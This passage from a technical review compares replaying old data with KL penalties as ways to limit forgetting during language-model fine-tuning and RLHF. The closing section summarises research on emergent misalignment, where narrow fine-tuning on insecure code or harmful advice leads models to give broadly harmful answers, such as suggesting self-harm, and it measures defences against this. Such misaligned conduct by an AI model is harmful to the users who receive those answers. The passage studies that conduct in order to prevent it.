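The absolute amounts of replayed text were tiny. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, having seen only 600,000 tokens of old text. But long runs need varied text. When Bethune and colleagues limited the smallest model's replay to a fixed pool of between 32,000 and 3.2 million pretraining tokens, small pools were enough for short fine-tuning runs. In long runs, the model went through a small pool many times, overfitted it and forgot more of everything else. Developers who replay a hand-selected set, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, could face the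 same problem if they train for long enough.

The share of replayed old text had little effect on the loss in the new domain. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a little replay lowered that loss as well.

These results don't show that 1% old text would have been enough for InstructGPT. In these fine-tuning runs, old and new text enter the same loss, so p sets both how much old text the model sees and how much weight that text gets. In PPO-ptx, γ sets the weight separately from the amount, and the pretraining loss often rose even with four pretraining examples per episode. Noise in the combined gradient may explain part of the difference. InstructGPT's training also did not stop at the best point on a validation curve.

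The measure of forgetting, loss on pretraining text, can also understate the damage. It is an average over the whole corpus, so it could barely rise even if a model lost a narrow ability almost entirely. InstructGPT's regressions showed up in reading tests and translation, and Bethune and colleagues did not run benchmarks of that kind.

### What replay does for the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can make a model better at the new task. So far, replay has been a way to protect old behavior, and the concern has been how much it reduces learning of the new task.

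They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions with answers. The total was fixed at 4 billion tokens, so any replay during fine-tuning came out of the pretraining budget. They measured gains in data efficiency, which is how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss on held-out target text. With the best share of replay, the gain was 1.87 times for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

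The replay shares that helped were much larger than 1%. Kotha and Liang tested shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the fine-tuning steps. Code tolerated the least replay, probably because the web corpus excluded code and so had the least in common with it. A share of 75% quadruples the number of fine-tuning steps for a given amount of target data, which is practical when the target set is small.

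Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons for the improvement. The loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning because the data changes suddenly, and replay makes the change less abrupt. A model also easily overfits a small dataset, and replaying old text reduces this overfitting. In a simple linear model, they found that a well-tuned penalty on the size of the weights worked better than replay. In language models, the equivalent penalty, weight decay, worked less well than replay, so the linear model explains only part of replay's effect.

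The effect held for larger models and for substitutes for the original training data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned to navigate websites, reached 32.86% accuracy without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data improved this by up to 4.5%. Replaying demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset helped less, even though they were closer to the new task. When the base Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying an open imitation of Llama's pretraining data raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

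Two differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with the Verilog result, where next-token training on substitute text did harm. First, Kotha and Liang's 8-billion-parameter experiments measured the new task, while the harm in the Verilog experiment was to old knowledge. Substitute text could well restrain overfitting and still pull the model away from its original predictions. Second, Kotha and Liang chose substitutes to imitate the latest stage of each model's training, with instruction data for the instruction-tuned model and web text for the other, whereas Marek and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned model raw pretraining text.

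Replay during fine-tuning does not fully make up for leaving target data out of pretraining. In a second set of experiments, Kotha and Liang used a single learning-rate schedule for both stages and included some of the target data in pretraining. The gains below are relative to a baseline with the same schedule, all the target data at the end, and no replay.

| Target data | Best gain from replay alone | Best gain when target data can also come early |
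|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |
| Mathematics | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
| Instructions | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |

Replay achieved all of the possible gain for code but less than half of it, on a logarithmic scale, for instructions. It stopped helping and could hurt when most of the target data was already in pretraining. Much of its benefit for the new task therefore seems to come from softening an abrupt change of data, which a different training order could have avoided.

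It's uncertain how far this applies to PPO-ptx. The policy writes new answers in every round, so it doesn't overfit a small, fixed set of them in the same way. InstructGPT did reuse its prompts, so the policy could have overfit those and the pretraining text could have limited this, but labelers did not clearly prefer the models trained with that text.

### The limit set by capacity

Replay can preserve old behavior only if the network has enough capacity for both old and new behavior. Marek and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of 6 million parameters, which they pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish while penalizing KL on self-generated text. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. After pretraining on 17,000, it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, and λ determined the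 balance between them.

They attribute this to the limit on how much information a network can hold, which earlier studies put at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at most 3 megabytes for 6 million parameters. A model that has already filled its capacity with English must overwrite some of that English to store Spanish. Every model they tried reached the target loss in Spanish with a weak penalty, though with severe forgetting, but the small or heavily trained ones failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data when the penalty was strong.

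A saturated network has few spare parameters like v in the toy model, so a data anchor would have to hold back new learning, much as a KL penalty does. Developers increasingly train small models on very large amounts of text, in some cases up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, to make them cheap to run. Those models may be the hardest to train further without forgetting, regardless of the anchor.

Where there is room, replay also saves time. Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting by itself, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new task. With old text in each batch, they could use a high rate with little forgetting. Similarly, the higher learning rates in the InstructGPT runs worked only with the pretraining mix.

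In these experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but replaying pretraining text with a KL penalty reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did. Most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer and learned only one new task, so it is still unclear how soon a model of current size would run out of capacity over many training stages.

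## How well on-policy training and a KL penalty preserve old abilities by themselves

A data anchor requires extra computation and suitable old text. The best argument for training without one is that a model may forget very little during reinforcement learning anyway. Most of the replay experiments above used supervised fine-tuning, and two recent comparisons found that on-policy training preserves old abilities far better than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a KL penalty.

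### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, on three new tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. For mathematics and chemistry, supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions written by stronger models. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and MMLU.

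Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning each achieved, because a model trained with milder settings both learns less and forgets less. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly level as accuracy on the new task rose, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new task at the expense of substantial losses elsewhere, most steeply in mathematics. The same difference appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. Supervised fine-tuning also had the same trade-off in larger language models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

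To look for the cause, the researchers built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it only on digits. The network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit with the same parity, so for an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct.

Many policies can be perfect at this task, but some are much further from the original network than others. The original network was trained on randomly chosen correct labels, so ideally it would give each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2. A policy that always answers 0 for even digits is log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats away in reverse KL. One that divides its answers equally between 0 and 4 is 0.92 nats away, and one that keeps the original probabilities is 0 nats away.

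The network forgot more about the clothing images as its KL from the original network grew, even though the KL was measured only on digits. Runs of both methods fell along a single curve. Forward KL accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, and reverse KL for 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%, even when the researchers weighted each change by its Fisher information on the old task, much as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, where both KL and forgetting were harder to estimate, forward KL accounted for 71%.

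In the most persuasive test, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the labels used for supervised fine-tuning. They worked out an "oracle" distribution, the perfectly accurate one closest to the original network's, by setting the probabilities of incorrect labels to zero and rescaling the others. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this distribution preserved more of the old abilities than reinforcement learning did. With labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning matched that network's trade-off between new and old abilities. The output distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

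A mathematical result helps explain why on-policy training stays close to the reference model. With rewards of 1 and 0, the reward-tilted reference multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) before rescaling. As β approaches zero, it approaches the oracle distribution, which contains only correct answers, in the same proportions as under the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest perfect policy even without a penalty in the objective, if the possible policies form a certain kind of family. They concede that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't form such a family.

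The proof also assumes that each update moves the policy nearly all the way to the reweighted distribution, whereas real updates are small steps that favor already common answers. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the other 0.4. The gradient of the expected reward is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 for the first answer's logit and 0.08 for the second's, so the first answer becomes more than twice as likely as the second. Ordinary policy gradients need not reach the closest solution exactly, which may be why training on the oracle's labels did better.

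Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning could come from training on the model's own answers or from making wrong answers less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two explanations separately on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers but took all its examples from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

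### On-policy data or the KL penalty

If on-policy data is what preserves old abilities, the KL penalty may contribute little. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following instructions that a program can check (IFEval), answering questions that test academic knowledge (MMLU), or combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target (Countdown). The researchers then measured the average drop in performance on the other two tasks, on a set of mathematics problems and on two safety datasets.

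The figures below are in percentage points, for the larger model of each family. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
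| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning also damaged conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after learning Countdown with reinforcement learning, and 0.0% after learning it with supervised fine-tuning.

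These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't compare an answer with others to the same prompt. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO. They forgot almost nothing after training on MMLU and Countdown, but training on IFEval led to a drop of 7.7 points for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen. IFEval tests instruction following, which is the closest of the three tasks to what InstructGPT's training taught, and reinforcement learning on it caused the most forgetting.

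Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason models keep their old abilities. Their ablation weakens the case for a data anchor, but it weakens the case for the KL penalty at least as much. If a model retains its abilities equally well without the penalty, its good scores with the penalty are no evidence that the penalty protected those abilities.

Another of their comparisons fits less well with the oracle experiment. In "Self-SFT", the initial model writes five answers to each prompt and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones. On average, these answers follow the initial model's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the oracle distribution. Yet Self-SFT on MMLU lowered the smallest Llama model's performance on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO.

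This is probably because a few samples per prompt don't convey a whole distribution. The smallest Llama model trained twice on the same answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and it probably learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Its forward KL from the initial model reached 39, but would have stayed small if the model had matched that distribution. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT but kept it from reaching the same accuracy on the new task. When Chen and colleagues collected fresh answers at the start of every epoch, supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded the usual accuracy with mild forgetting or none. Data that starts close to the model apparently has to be updated as the model changes.

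KL also looks like a weaker predictor of forgetting in their measurements than in *RL's Razor*. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL on the new task and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variance. GRPO on Countdown gave the smallest Llama model a KL of 70.6 with no drop, while Self-SFT on MMLU gave the smallest Qwen model a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. Answer length may explain some of this mismatch, since KL is summed over an answer's tokens. Each KL estimate also used only 100 examples.

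### A theory with an old mode and a new one

Chen and colleagues illustrated their findings with a simulated model whose outputs form two bell curves, or modes, one for old behavior and one for new. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved theorems about this kind of model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Suppose the model already represents both modes perfectly, and only w, the probability it gives to the old mode, can change.

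Training on new data alone minimizes the forward KL from the new mode to the model. If the modes don't overlap, this equals

−log(1 − w),

which is 1.39 nats at w = 0.75 and falls to zero only at w = 0. The old mode disappears because every bit of probability it holds is probability that the new data could use. The last of it goes slowly. If training follows the gradient in the log-odds of w, then w shrinks at the rate w²(1 − w), so going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%.

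Replay changes where this process ends. If a fraction λ of the data comes from the old mode, the loss is, up to a constant,

−λ log w − (1 − λ) log(1 − w),

and its minimum is at w = λ. The model keeps exactly the share of old behavior that the training data contains.

For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyze reverse KL from the model to a target that gives the old mode a desired weight w*. The KL is lowest when the model also gives the old mode weight w*, so the old mode survives. Learning the new mode could still distort the old one. If the old mode is already correct, the gradient that could move it depends on how much the modes overlap. The bound on that overlap shrinks as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

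Under reverse KL, replay can instead leave the objective unchanged, because the trainer can weight each sample to correct for the extra old ones. Replay still helps by making small batches less likely to miss the old mode. If w is 1%, a batch of 64 samples from the model has a 53% chance of containing nothing from the old mode, in which case the update is computed as if only new behavior existed. Drawing 5% of the samples from old data lowers that chance to about 2%. The correcting weights never exceed 1/(1 − λ), so they add little noise.

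The theorems show that a model keeps the behavior its target contains, regardless of the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse-KL theorem assumes a target that includes the old behavior. Forward KL toward the same target also ends at w = w*, which is the replay result with λ = w*. Reverse KL toward the new mode alone would end at w = 0.

In real reinforcement learning, the reward and the KL penalty determine whether the target contains the old behavior. Suppose a reference model divides its probability equally between the old and new modes, and the reward is 1 for new behavior and 0 for old. By the formula for the reward-tilted reference, the old mode keeps 27% of the probability when the penalty weight β is 1, but only about 0.005% when β is 0.1. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan similarly conclude that TTT-Discover, a recent method that favors the highest rewards, can put all its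 probability on the better-rewarded mode if its KL anchor is too weak.

The theory also leaves out prompts. Its old and new behavior compete for probability within a single distribution, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for each prompt. The model can learn mathematics without taking probability away from French translation, because the two tasks mostly use different prompts. This may be why replay works better in practice than in the theory, where 1% old data would preserve only 1% old behavior. In experiments by Bethune and colleagues, 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting in large models. A language model's tasks also share parameters, which is a harder problem, and the theory mostly omits it by giving each mode its own center.

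### Models that did forget

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares finished models released by other developers with the checkpoints they came from. It tests nearly 30 such pairs on 12 benchmarks, which it divides into about 100 subjects.

They counted individual questions because an average can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 10% go from wrong to right. The average stays the same, even though the model now misses one in eight of the questions it used to get right.

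Some of those losses would have been lucky guesses. If a and a′ are the accuracies before and after training, and each question has k options, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

[ (1 − a) / (k − 1) ] · (1 − a′).

In the example, this is (0.2/3) × 0.2, or 1.3%, which leaves 8.7% as forgetting. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low and above 20% high.

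The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but a model that is merely unsure could also change its answer between runs. To check for this, the researchers looked at questions on which a model gave consistent results across random seeds and found the same trends.

In a 2025 version of the paper, Harmon and colleagues report how much the Qwen2.5 models forgot during instruction tuning. Total forgetting was 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 6.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had truly known the answers to about 50% of the questions and the larger to 72%, so they lost roughly 17% and 9% of what they knew. Forgetting was much higher in some subjects. In general knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter model forgot 23.4% out of a possible 76.9%. These figures cover all of instruction tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement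 learning.

Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among models trained for reasoning, and they call any difference negligible in practice. For models trained from a base checkpoint, forgetting was generally low, but it was moderate for general knowledge and high for culture. The culture group contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

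One model trained with GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, showed forgetting in every category. Much of this came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the model sometimes produced random text in several languages. The measured forgetting shrank when another language model extracted the answers. A developer might still count the format failures as forgetting, since the model could follow the format before, but they are weaker evidence of lost knowledge.

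Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it also barely improved at mathematics, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left it largely unchanged. The clearest pattern they found was that models trained only on mathematics or code forgot more than those trained on a broad mixture, and the researchers suggest mixing in general data before redesigning the loss.

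These results conflict with the other two studies less than they appear to. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues started each method from the same checkpoint with the same prompts, which makes their comparison of methods much stronger. The models in the survey differ in starting point, data and amount of training, and these differences could easily mask an advantage of reinforcement learning. The survey does give a reason to distrust average scores, which both controlled studies used to judge forgetting. A model whose average fell by only 0.3 points could have lost many correct answers and gained about as many new ones.

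### From the new task to unrelated material

The KL on mathematics prompts doesn't directly measure changes in translation or reading comprehension, but it can still predict losses on those tasks if training tends to change the model's behavior on all of them together. In the earlier toy model with parameters u and v, if training moves only u, the KL on the prompt determines the KL on the document, and plotting one against the other gives a perfect curve. The curve would have a different slope on another task, and if v moved as well, one KL would no longer determine the other. This fits the evidence fairly well, since the relationship is tight within one small experiment and loose across several tasks and models.

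KL may also stop predicting forgetting once a trainer controls it directly. In most of the runs in *RL's Razor*, KL was a by-product of how the model learned the task. InstructGPT's β sweep pushed KL down directly, and the reading scores still didn't fully recover. The best evidence that lowering KL on purpose reduces forgetting is the oracle experiment, where forgetting fell. But that experiment used a small image classifier, and it lowered KL by choosing labels closer to the original model's predictions, not by adding a penalty that works against the reward.

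Shenfeld and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain neighbors, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning seems to have left the processing of ordinary text largely intact in that experiment, though similar representations don't guarantee similar answers.

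InstructGPT forgot much more than these recent models did under reinforcement learning. One of several plausible reasons is that it trained for longer, about 4,000 optimizer steps. Chen and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, or roughly 190 to 310 steps if their batch sizes are measured in prompts. In InstructGPT's longest runs, reading scores kept falling as training continued, so a short run could end before much of the damage appears.

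The rewards were also different. Under GRPO, once all the answers to a prompt are correct, the reward gives no further gradient. InstructGPT's reward model would give almost any two answers different scores, so there was always something left to improve. The theorem about ending at the closest solution also requires a reward of 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover a learned score like InstructGPT's.

The language models in both controlled studies had already been instruction-tuned. The researchers measured forgetting from that point, so their results exclude any ability lost during instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 itself, and their figures therefore include the whole change from a model that continues text to one that answers requests.

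The tests differed as well. Chen and colleagues' non-target tasks used the same chat format as the training prompts, so a change in behavior on them is more likely to affect the KL on the training prompts. InstructGPT lost the most on reading comprehension after worked examples and on translation from French, and neither controlled study tested those abilities.

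## Direct comparisons of the two anchors in reinforcement learning

A fair comparison of the two anchors would start from the same checkpoint, use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and try several strengths of each anchor. It would then compare how much the models retained after gaining the same reward. Matching the reward matters because any anchor can preserve old behavior if it is strong enough to stop the model from learning. InstructGPT's two sweeps came close to this design but covered only one small model and two reading tests. Later studies extend the comparison to vision, conduct and video, though each departs from the design in ways that affect its results.

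### Reading, translation and common sense

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran tests much like InstructGPT's on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. They tuned the model to follow instructions and then trained it on a reward for helpful and harmless answers. They compared its scores with those of the instruction-tuned model on reading (SQuAD and DROP), French-to-English translation and four sets of multiple-choice questions that they group as common sense. As the reward rose, the reading and translation scores kept falling, while the common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

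Most of their experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those answers. They tested replay with rejection sampling, mixing in 0.25 to 4 times as much pretraining text as alignment data. They tested the KL penalty with PPO, at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

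They compared each anchor with model averaging, which changes nothing during training. If θ₀ holds the weights before reward training and θ the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

with α between 0 and 1. Averaging needs no old text, and one training run yields a whole range of compromises between reward and retention. It gave a much better compromise than the KL penalty did, although a larger penalty did reduce forgetting somewhat. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on common sense and translation.

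The two anchors were never tested in the same experiment, so replay's better result than averaging in at least one comparison doesn't show that replay is better than the KL penalty. The replay runs were also closer to supervised fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first ran rejection sampling until the reward settled, collecting the best answers along the way. They then fine-tuned the starting model on that fixed collection with pretraining text mixed in. Supervised training on fixed answers tends to cause more forgetting than on-policy training does, so replay may have had more forgetting to counteract than the KL penalty had.

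The rejection sampling experiments do include a checkpoint anchor that is a closer match for replay. It penalizes the squared difference between the trained model's output probabilities and the starting model's. Averaging beat nearly every method in that group, but the researchers do not compare this penalty directly with replay. They tried the penalty at only three strengths, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, so they could easily have missed the best one.

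In more than 20 runs, PPO with a KL coefficient β below 0.05 made the model collapse before it reached its highest reward, so the comparison only covered values from 0.05 to 0.2. The results don't show what a much stronger penalty would have preserved.

Lin and colleagues suggest that replay fell short because it covered so little of the pretraining data. OpenLLaMA had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the largest replay set was four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data, or about 0.13% of the total. (They put the share at about 0.03%, which matches a replay set the same size as the alignment data.) Poor coverage seems unlikely to explain a loss of common sense, which appears often in web text. In the fine-tuning runs by Bethune and colleagues, 600,000 tokens of old text prevented most of the rise in pretraining loss.

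Another possible reason is that replay pulled the model toward the wrong behavior. The researchers measured drops in performance relative to the instruction-tuned model, but replay trained the model on raw pretraining text. If instruction tuning had improved the answers to multiple-choice questions, pretraining text would do little to protect that gain, while averaging with the instruction-tuned weights would protect it directly.

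A follow-up, *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), does the merging during training. It combines each gradient with the change that supervised fine-tuning made to the weights, and reports higher rewards and less forgetting than averaging after training. It says replay may be impractical because developers keep their alignment data private.

### Skills outside the current task

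Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that a KL penalty cannot guarantee that a model keeps its knowledge of anything outside the current task, because the penalty is computed on that task. For instance, if a model that accepts images trains on geometry problems, the penalty may barely change even if the model gets worse at finding a dog in a photograph.

Game-playing agents can lose skills in a similar way. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that had learned during pretraining to play well in parts of a game they did not visit early in fine-tuning. For example, an agent might know how to survive on the deep levels of a dungeon but start fine-tuning on the upper ones. The early updates change parameters that it uses on both the upper and deep levels, so it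 can lose its skill on the deep levels before it reaches them. In NetHack, a dungeon game, standard methods for retaining knowledge raised the best score of any neural model from about 5,000 points to over 10,000 in one scenario.

A penalty averaged over the agent's own moves would not cover the deep levels until the agent reached them. Stored positions from those levels would cover them from the start, whether the target was the recorded move or the old policy's preferences. This is a reason to use old contexts, but it doesn't favor either target.

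Phan and colleagues designed a replay method, RECAP, to fill this gap in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had found that several open models trained for reasoning were worse than their base models at perception. RECAP mixes old kinds of task into reinforcement learning and keeps adjusting how much each objective counts. For every objective, it averages the loss over the last 10 steps (μ) and over the 10 steps before those (μ′), and measures the spread σ over all 20. The objective's priority is

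s = μ′/μ + σ/(μ + μ′),

and its weight is proportional to exp(s/5). An objective therefore counts for more if its loss is still falling or is noisy.

The adjustments are usually small. Late in training, the reward for correct formatting had leveled off, which gives s ≈ 1. The reward for correct reasoning fluctuated the most, with a noise term of about 0.3, which gives s ≈ 1.3. The weight on reasoning is then only exp(0.3/5) ≈ 1.06 times the weight on formatting.

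The formula can also work against retention. If the model is forgetting an old task, the loss on that task rises and μ′/μ drops below 1. Unless the loss is also very noisy, the formula then gives the task less weight, even though it needs more.

In the larger of their two experiments, Phan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps on about 70,000 problems in mathematics and image understanding. The replayed tasks were drawing a box around a described object and reading text in images. Only the text-reading task used a data anchor in the strict sense, a next-token loss on stored answers. For the box-drawing task, the model generated new answers and received a reward based on how well its box overlapped the correct one. PPO-ptx has no counterpart to this rewarded practice on an old task.

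The table gives five of the nine benchmark scores.

| Training | LISA (locating objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | VizWiz (everyday photos) | MMMU-Pro (academic reasoning) | MathVerse (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 62.5 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 54.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
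| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the LISA score by 7.6 points and the OCRBench score by about 1, and raised the other seven scores. Replay eliminated the drop on LISA. But LISA tests whether the model can locate a described object, which is very close to what the replayed box-drawing task trains, so this result is weaker evidence that replay preserves skills the replayed tasks don't train.

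Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to equal-weight replay left the LISA score unchanged, raised the OCRBench score by 1.5 points, and lowered the other seven scores by up to 3.7 points. For a developer who already replays suitable tasks, the penalty therefore seems to hurt performance more than it helps preserve it.

That does not show that replay preserves more than a KL penalty does, because the study has no run with the penalty alone. Phan and colleagues label the combined run "LwF", after learning without forgetting, but the original method by Li and Hoiem uses no old data. They also tried only one value of β in this comparison. A stronger penalty without replay might have protected LISA too, but with some loss in reasoning, and the experiment did not measure how large that loss would be.

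RECAP scored 7.9 points higher than equal weights on VizWiz and 4.8 higher on MathVerse, which are large gains for such modest changes in weight. The tables give one score per benchmark with no measure of variation between runs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Replay also shortened the model's reasoning on the new task. By the end of training, the RECAP model used about 27 words of reasoning per question, compared with about 67 for the reasoning-only model. Perception tasks reward direct answers, and the model evidently learned to answer mathematics questions more directly too.

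### Good conduct

A developer may care more about preserving a model's behavior than its abilities. Betley and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested ways to prevent this during training, including a checkpoint anchor and several data anchors.

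They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The checkpoint anchor was a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the same harmful examples. The data anchors mixed in harmless requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the harmful data. These came in three versions:

- a random sample from an existing dataset of requests and answers;
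- examples from that dataset that deliberately misaligned models found much less probable than the original model did, with refusals removed;
- a random sample of the requests, with new answers written by the original model.

Another language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 24 general questions. The researchers also measured how often the models gave harmful answers within the narrow domain. Together, these measurements show whether an anchor prevents the broad change while still letting the model learn the narrow behavior, which in other cases would be harmless and something a customer had paid for. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the four datasets.

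| Anchor | 7B: misaligned in general | 7B: incoherent in general | 7B: learned the narrow task | 32B: misaligned in general | 32B: incoherent in general | 32B: learned the narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
| Selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 40.7 |
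| Model's own answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 42.9 |

The KL penalty did about as well as the data anchors on conduct in the smaller model and better in the larger one. It also kept answers far more coherent than random or selected examples did. The penalty was therefore better for keeping the model as it was, but models trained with it learned only about half as much of the narrow task, while the data anchors barely interfered with learning it.

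Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of each anchor. When they reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.03, the 7-billion-parameter model learned the narrow task almost fully, but 10.7% of its general answers were misaligned. At 0.3, almost none of its general answers were misaligned, but it learned much less of the narrow task, scoring only 4.5%. As in reward training, the penalty applies to the same answers that training is meant to change.

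The data anchors could be made stronger without this drawback. With ten times as many random examples, misaligned answers fell to 0.4% and the narrow score stayed at 35.3%. But 26% of the general answers were now incoherent, compared with 18% when the model trained on the harmful data alone.

Mixing in the model's own answers largely avoided that problem in the 32-billion-parameter model. When the researchers raised the share of these answers to 20% of the harmful data, misaligned answers fell to 0.9% and incoherent ones to 0.4%, while the narrow score was still 40.9%. The method helped coherence less in the smaller model. It is a form of generative replay, which Marek and colleagues found effective for preserving knowledge.

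Kaczér and colleagues recommend selecting examples. This method did best in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the larger model, with only 5% added data, it left more misaligned answers than the KL penalty did. Each score comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the anchors' strengths after testing them on the same four datasets, so small differences between scores mean little.

Results on two harmless tasks suggest that a KL penalty obstructs learning most when the task contradicts something the model already does with confidence. The first task was arithmetic with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Models trained without an anchor solved 30% to 38% of these problems, as did most of those trained with data anchors, but models trained with the KL penalty solved at most 1%. The second task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000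 speakers. The penalty did no harm there, and the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it.

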